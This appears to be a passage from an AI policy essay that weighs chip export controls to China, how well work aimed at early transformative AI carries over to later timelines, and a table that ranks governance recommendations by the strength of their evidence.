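| AI arrives | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | Keep chip controls and close gaps such as renting; don't count on new equipment controls | Guard model weights first; use chip controls to limit how many copies China can run |
| 2029–2035 | Tighten controls on both chips and equipment | Keep chip controls, and prepare for powerful AI in many hands |
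| After 2035 | Keep equipment controls; allow more chip sales if bans are speeding up China's industry | Sell more chips and compete on adoption |

Export controls can be useful even if they leak. If the United States starts with ten times China's computing power and smuggling increases China's by half, the United States still has 6.7 times as much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says smuggling is reportedly widespread and no longer considers American chips a permanent chokepoint. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, an analyst named Sanders agrees that smuggling is a problem but argues that controls still make AI development much more expensive for China. Sanders thinks technology that verifies a chip's location could almost eliminate smuggling.

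The strongest objection is still Ord's worry about later dates, and The Cipher Brief reports that controls have greatly accelerated China's effort to make its own chips. But Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the Trump administration may be sacrificing a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability with China. The two sides disagree about whether selling chips would slow China's own industry enough to offset the computing power China gained.

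With the arrival date this uncertain, keeping the existing chip controls seems safer than dropping them, because the United States can lift a ban in a day but can't take back chips it has sold. That advantage would disappear if the ban were building up a Chinese industry that would otherwise stay small, so the case for the controls needs regular review. Constantly changing the rules would also cause problems, since a ban that lasts only a year may end before it affects a single new model, and Chatham House notes that inconsistent policies make it hard for companies in the supply chain to plan.

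### Does work for an early arrival also help later?

People who can't predict when AI will arrive may be able to choose work that is useful whether it comes early or late. Ord's essay on broad timelines started a dispute over how much work aimed at an early arrival would still help if AI came later.

One reader agreed with many of Ord's points but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. They put a 25% chance on fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. They expected work aimed at early arrival to stay fairly useful and do little harm if AI came later, but thought work aimed at later arrival was less likely to help if AI came early. Besides the usual arguments about leverage, they thought people plan more realistically with a specific near-term situation in mind.

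The amount of transfer can decide what to work on. Suppose a project designed for an early arrival is worth 10 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. A project designed for a late arrival is worth 10 if AI comes late but only 2 if it comes early. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the early project is better when

10p + 6(1 − p) > 2p + 10(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

If the early project were worth only 2 in the late case, p would have to be above 50% for the early project to be the better choice. If it did 5 points of harm in that case, p would have to be above 65%. With the first set of values, the early project is better if "early" means within five years, but the late project is better if "early" means within two and a half.

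Whether a project stays useful across timelines depends on what it leaves behind. Better computer security and people trained to inspect AI companies would probably still be useful in 2035, unlike close ties to executives who have since left. Ord also warns against compromising one's values to please whoever is in power now, or saying things that would discredit AI safety if the transformation took longer.

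A risky project that looks worthwhile on a short timeline can also be a bad choice on a longer one. A funder who expects AI within five years might back a founder with doubtful judgment because there seems to be no time to find someone better. If AI takes 20 years, the field could spend much of that time dealing with the consequences, so the funder should weigh that possible harm when deciding.

Ord thinks people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly against an early arrival, and may even be betting on it. Another reader disagreed, arguing that too many of them work on alignment and too few on delaying AI, and complained that research on other problems rarely explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. It would be useful to ask the people on each project when they expect results and what would happen to those results if AI came first. Counting how many people say they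 expect AI early won't settle the disagreement, because they may still be doing work that takes ten years.

A project can also fail to transfer because its planners misjudged the configuration. In 2022, some AI governance specialists advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to focus more on companies than on national governments. The specialists thought governments would act too slowly and probably stay out of the race. Critics replied that governments would get involved as AI became more powerful, and they turned out to be right when the commerce secretary wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. The advice depended on a guess about what governments would do, although it seemed to follow from an early date.

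### Ten or so recommendations, sorted

The table sorts common recommendations by what would change them. "Configuration" includes the number of actors, alignment difficulty, and the ease of catching up. A stable measure may still need to start early if its lead time is long.

None of these recommendations has been tested in practice. "Moderate" evidence means relevant measurements or agreement between people who otherwise disagree, and "weak" evidence means one group's judgment or a model whose main inputs nobody has measured.

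| Recommendation | Classification | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI expertise in government | Stable | Kapoor and colleagues agree on it despite opposed timelines; participants in RAND's exercises also wanted it | Moderate |
| Require transparency and independent audits | Stable | Kapoor and colleagues agree on the principle, though not on every detail | Moderate |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems alone | Stable for now | Kapoor and colleagues agree, but the *AI 2027* group might relax the rule later | Moderate |
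| Repair software flaws faster | Stable | Repairs often take months, while many attacks start within a week | Moderate |
| Build biological surveillance and early warning | Stable | Shenk and colleagues propose it after ten exercises; it also helps against natural outbreaks | Weak to moderate |
| Guard frontier model weights | Configuration-dependent | Theft adds an important rival if there are few actors, but changes little if there are many | Weak; nobody has measured the payoffs |
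| Merge leading Western AI projects | Configuration-dependent | Armstrong and colleagues' model usually favors fewer teams; Forethought warns about concentrated power | Weak |
| Pursue a global moratorium | Configuration-dependent and date-dependent | Convergence Analysis favors it if alignment is very hard and AI is near | Weak |
| Restrict chip exports to China | Configuration-dependent and date-dependent | Lead times, China's chip supply and the ease of copying models affect the result | Moderate that it depends on both; weak on the best policy |
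| Recruit students and found research fields | Date-dependent | Ord's examples took years to pay off, and such work loses value if AI arrives first | Moderate |
| Spend AI safety money faster | Mainly date-dependent | Cook and Corlouer's model favors much faster spending for early dates, especially if alignment is hard | Moderate on direction; weak on the amount |
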